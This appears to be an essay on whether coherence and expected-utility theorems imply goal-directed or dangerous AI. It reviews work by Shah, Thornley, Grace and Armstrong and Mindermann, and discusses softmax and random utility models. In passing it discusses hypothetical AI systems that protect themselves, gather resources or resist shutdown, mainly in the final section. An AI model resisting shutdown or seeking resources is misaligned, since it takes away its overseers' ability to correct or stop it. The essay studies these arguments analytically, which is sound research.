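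The recipe doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Most of their axioms are about gambles, and Shah points out that when a known policy leads to a single history, an observer sees no choices between gambles. Only transitivity still applies, and ranking the actual history above all others satisfies it.

Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. All three maximize expected utility for some utility function, but none of them pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. So we can't infer that an agent has goals, let alone dangerous ones, just because some utility function fits it.

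The argument is valid, and its premises are hard to dispute. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds the issue more complicated than Shah does but agrees with the broad conclusion. Shah still accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems, and that a system maximizing an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

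### A robot that twitches at random

Shah's recipe needs a deterministic policy. To extend it to a policy that randomizes, we can move all the randomness to the start.

Suppose a robot twitches left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, independently each second. Over two seconds, it follows the plan left-left with probability 0.49, left-right and right-left with probability 0.21 each, and right-right with probability 0.09. We can instead draw one of these plans with the same probabilities before the robot starts, and give the robot Shah's utility function for that plan. The robot then maximizes expected utility on every draw, and its behavior looks exactly as it did before. The same method works for a robot that reacts to its surroundings if we draw an action in advance for every history that might arise.

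This is a random utility model whose options are whole plans. Since there is only one menu, regularity can't fail. Even the quantilizer satisfies it, because the menu it faces is now part of the history, so its choices from two options and from four belong to different histories.

This utility function gives the robot no reason to protect its motors. The robot gets its point for taking whatever action the policy takes after each history, so if a motor burns out, it still gets the point by sending the usual signal to the dead motor. A robot that maximized the number of twitches would protect its motors, but the standard reasons for expecting a maximizer to protect itself or gather resources don't apply to this one.

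In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants that every object in the universe maximizes some utility function of this kind, but replies that if modeling something as a maximizer is a *good idea*, its behavior will seem goal-directed to the person modeling it. Modeling the twitching robot this way isn't a good idea, because with two actions and twenty steps, Shah's table has to cover 1,048,575 histories, and nobody can fill it in without already knowing the policy. By contrast, the description "this program tries to win at chess" is short and helps predict moves in positions nobody has seen before.

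### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Another reply restricts what the utility function may depend on. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *a simple toy coherence theorem*, consider an agent that moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps. Each action has a known result, and only the final state has any value.

Suppose the states are three rooms, the agent can get from any room to any other in one step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in room *x*, it passes up room *y*, so for the policy to be optimal, *x* must be at least as good as *y*. The reverse holds when it starts in *y*, and the same reasoning applies to the third room. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy rules out all but equal values exactly when conflicting choices of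 this kind link all the final states. If the agent can also get rewards along the way, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial rewards, as in Shah's construction.

So "maximizes utility" rules out some policies once we say what the utility is about. Wentworth and Lorell stress that their theorem leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't cover choices among gambles. The theorem also needs several starting points, because if the agent always starts in *x*, staying there is just what an agent that prefers *x* would do. And if each state includes a record of how the agent got there, "*x*, having started in *x*" and "*x*, having started in *y*" are different outcomes, and any policy again counts as a utility maximizer.

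Requiring utility to increase with a resource has a similar effect. Suppose each twitch moves the robot one step and uses one unit of battery charge, and the robot could also lie still. Let its utility depend only on its final position and remaining charge, with more charge always better. In 42% of two-second runs, the robot twitches once in each direction and ends up where it started with two units less charge. Lying still would have been better under every utility function of this kind, so a random utility model restricted to such functions gives these plans zero probability, whatever the distribution of the shocks. The model therefore can't fit the robot's behavior.

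But this test is informative only because we assumed that the robot wants charge, and nothing about the robot supports that assumption. A similar assumption is more plausible for an AI system trained on the results of long tasks, where wasted steps and money lower the score. That would be a reason to expect the system to care about results, but the reason comes from how people train the system, not from a theorem about rational choice.

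### What the cited theorems prove

Once the outcomes are fixed, some agents can't be represented as expected-utility maximizers. The argument about AI then needs a theorem showing that these agents are liable to make dominated choices. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviews the results people cite for this and finds that none of them shows it.

| Result | What it shows | What the argument still lacks |
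|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | A link between the axioms and dominated choices |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose | Any restriction on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms work like probabilities | Any claim about preferences |
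| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Thornley's own counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose it can't rank its lost wedding album against a Fabergé egg, even when a dollar is added to the egg. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them.

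The rule would also stop the dealer who repeatedly charges 0.1 to swap two equally good items, if the agent can't rank one item against the other minus a small fee. After giving up *x* for *y*, the agent would have to pay a second fee to get *x* back. It would then have *x* minus 0.2, which is worse than the *x* it turned down, so it refuses. It loses at most one fee over 100 offers. But it has to remember what it has turned down, and its choices no longer follow softmax.

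Thornley is right that no cited theorem closes the gap. This doesn't show that capable agents *will* have incomplete preferences or follow such a rule. Money-pump arguments may still give some evidence about what those agents will do.

Shah holds that every agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, whereas Thornley holds that some can't. Both can be right, because Shah lets utility depend on whole histories while Thornley takes the options as given. The argument about AI therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes can include anything, capable agents maximize expected utility, but so does every other agent, including the twitching robot. If outcomes are fixed, calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer rules out some behavior, but no theorem shows that capable agents must be expected-utility maximizers.

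### Pressure toward consistency

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts Shah's construction but objects to the lesson people draw from it. Grace argues that coherence arguments can matter without ruling out any behavior, because they may make some behavior more likely, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants as well as what it does.

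In Grace's example, an assistant bot agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer can still find a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that values agreeing to things. But if the bot is actually driven by a desire for gym access, better access and money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the bot and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

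Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent mostly unchanged but less conflicted. If it used to be indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably end up valuing red balls at about twelve blue ones. It is unlikely to end up wanting the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. Since it wastes less, it will generally be better at getting what it wants, and so more goal-directed.

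This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator, because the robot has no preferences that could conflict. For agents with preferences, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for the pressure toward coherence to change those preferences. The agent must be able to detect the problem, expect losses large enough to make it a priority, treat those losses as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its preferences. It adds that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace notes that people's choices in the Allais paradox are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

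A softmax agent faces the pressure only if the shocks are errors. The pressure weakens as the temperature falls, because the remaining errors lose the agent less utility. The agent may therefore stay slightly random if removing the last errors would lose it more utility than leaving them in.

Grace concludes that the pressure toward coherence at least weakly favors goal-directed behavior, and therefore risk. Whether it adds risk depends on what the agent wanted to begin with, because coherence would make the agent better at acting on its preferences, and those might be harmless. For example, an agent that cares most about never deceiving its user could become more coherent by deceiving the user less often.

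### Separating goals from competence

Grace's argument is about what an agent actually wants, but we can't learn that from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study an AI that tries to learn a human's goals, but the same reasoning applies to a human studying an AI.

We can split an agent into a *reward function*, which specifies what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. Perfect maximization is one planner, and choosing with a particular set of biases is another. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner may ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

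Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, but the idea carries over to softmax. Three different agents could choose *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1:

| Planner | What the agent wants |
|---|---|
| Softmax, favoring high utilities | *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 |
| Reversed softmax, favoring low utilities | *a* = −2, *b* = −1, *c* = 0 |
| Fixed probabilities, ignoring utilities | Nothing: all options equal |

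An assistant that accepted the second description would try to help the agent by giving it *c*. More observations wouldn't correct the mistake, because all three descriptions can agree on every choice in every environment.

Preferring the simplest description of a policy isn't enough to identify someone's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such pair determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But adding a little code to the policy's program produces a degenerate pair, such as a perfect maximizer with Shah's utility function or a planner that ignores an empty reward function. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little length,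 so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish someone's goals from their opposite.

A sensible description of a person, by contrast, has to specify where the person makes mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description that treats this influence as a bias has to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex than the degenerate ones, but they don't prove it. The results they do prove also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since for any description, someone could design a language in which its program is very short.

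They conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which we can't get from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

If we assume one part of an agent's description, such as its utility, its behavior can reveal another, such as its beliefs. Suppose an agent wants to cure as many patients as possible and must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one whose success rate we control. If it switches to the new treatment once that rate passes 60%, it must believe that the familiar one works 60% of the time. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalizes this method. For certain agents whose utility we know, it recovers their model of what causes what. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) covers cases where the model remains uncertain.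 It examines which actions the agent might take in new circumstances, given all the models of the world that fit its past behavior.

### Does the utility function describe a mind?

Philosophers disagree about what a representation theorem shows even when an agent's preferences obey all the axioms. In a 2016 paper, Samir Okasha contrasts two views. The *mentalist* view, more common among philosophers, is that beliefs and utilities are real psychological states. The *behaviorist* view, more common among economists, is that they are only a compact way to summarize preferences.

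Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 why the theorems don't establish that an agent has probabilities in its head or calculates expected utilities. Suppose an agent's choices fit ordinary probabilities and expected utility. We can replace each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. We then change the decision rule so that it weights each utility by the degree of belief minus 1. A coin flip between utilities of 2 and 0 now scores 4.5 × 2 + 4.5 × 0 = 9 instead of 1. Every other option's score also becomes nine times larger, so the new beliefs and rule lead to the same choices as the old ones.

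Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg drew a stronger conclusion in 2011, arguing that we can't use representation theorems to establish what beliefs and utilities are or to justify the rule of maximizing expected utility. Okasha prefers the mentalist view for describing how agents behave, but thinks the behaviorist view is indispensable for saying how they should choose.

Grace needs something like the mentalist view, because the pressure toward coherence acts on preferences inside the agent. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

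For softmax, the corresponding difference is whether the program computes realized utilities, as the Gumbel-max trick does. A mentalist can check this by reading the code. But finding these numbers wouldn't show that the program wants what they measure, because a programmer may have added them only to make sampling faster.

### When a representation predicts something

We can ask whether a utility function predicts an agent's behavior without settling what is in the agent's mind. The prediction depends on what we assume about the shocks. Suppose we have seen an agent take *a* over *b* 73.1% of the time, *b* over *c* 73.1%, and *a* over *c* 88.1%. How often will it take *a* when all three are available?

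| Assumption | Predicted share of *a* |
|---|---|
| Independent Gumbel shocks, the same on every menu | 66.5% |
| Any distribution of shocks, the same on every menu | 61.2% to 73.1% |
| A distribution of shocks that may change with the menu | 0% to 100% |
| A random utility over whole histories | 0% to 100% |

The next observation could contradict the first two assumptions, but the last two allow any result, so their fit to the data is not evidence for them.

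The utilities also need restrictions. Suppose an agent takes the left corridor, where there is a cherry, 73.1% of the time, and the empty right corridor otherwise. At temperature 1, it could be a softmax agent that values the cherry at 1, or one that values walking down the left corridor at 1. If we move the cherry to the right corridor, the first agent will go left only 26.9% of the time, but the second will still go left 73.1% of the time. We can predict what the agent will do after the move only if we know whether its utility depends on the cherry or the corridor.

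*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem for agents that plan ahead. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior. If every action has a nonzero probability, one that always works sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of that action's probability. By the log-sum formula, every situation then has a value of log 1, or zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one future to another, and softmax returns the original probabilities. This reward function is the softmax version of Shah's construction. It fits the original behavior perfectly, but if we move the cherry and apply the same reward function to the corridors, it predicts that the agent will behave as before.

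Economists avoid such reward functions because they want to predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high, so there is little past variation from which to learn what a tax cut would do. Economists fitted a model of what Danish consumers want from a car and used it to calculate the effects of other tax rates. A reward function that only rewarded Danes for doing what they did in the past would be useless for this. In another of their examples, Google fitted route preferences to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

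To count as evidence about an AI system, a utility function should likewise come from a class we chose in advance, with shocks whose distribution stays fixed, and it should predict choices on menus we didn't use to fit it. Even then, it may describe something harmless. Shah's agent that always chooses the action starting with "A" meets these conditions. Its utility function takes one line to write, needs no shocks, and correctly predicts its choice from any menu with exactly one such action. The agent will accept shutdown if the options are "Accept" and "Resist", and avoid it if they are "Shut down" and "Avoid shutdown". To tell whether an agent would resist shutdown however the options are worded, we would need a utility function that depends on what happens after shutdown and that has already predicted what the agent will give up to stay on.
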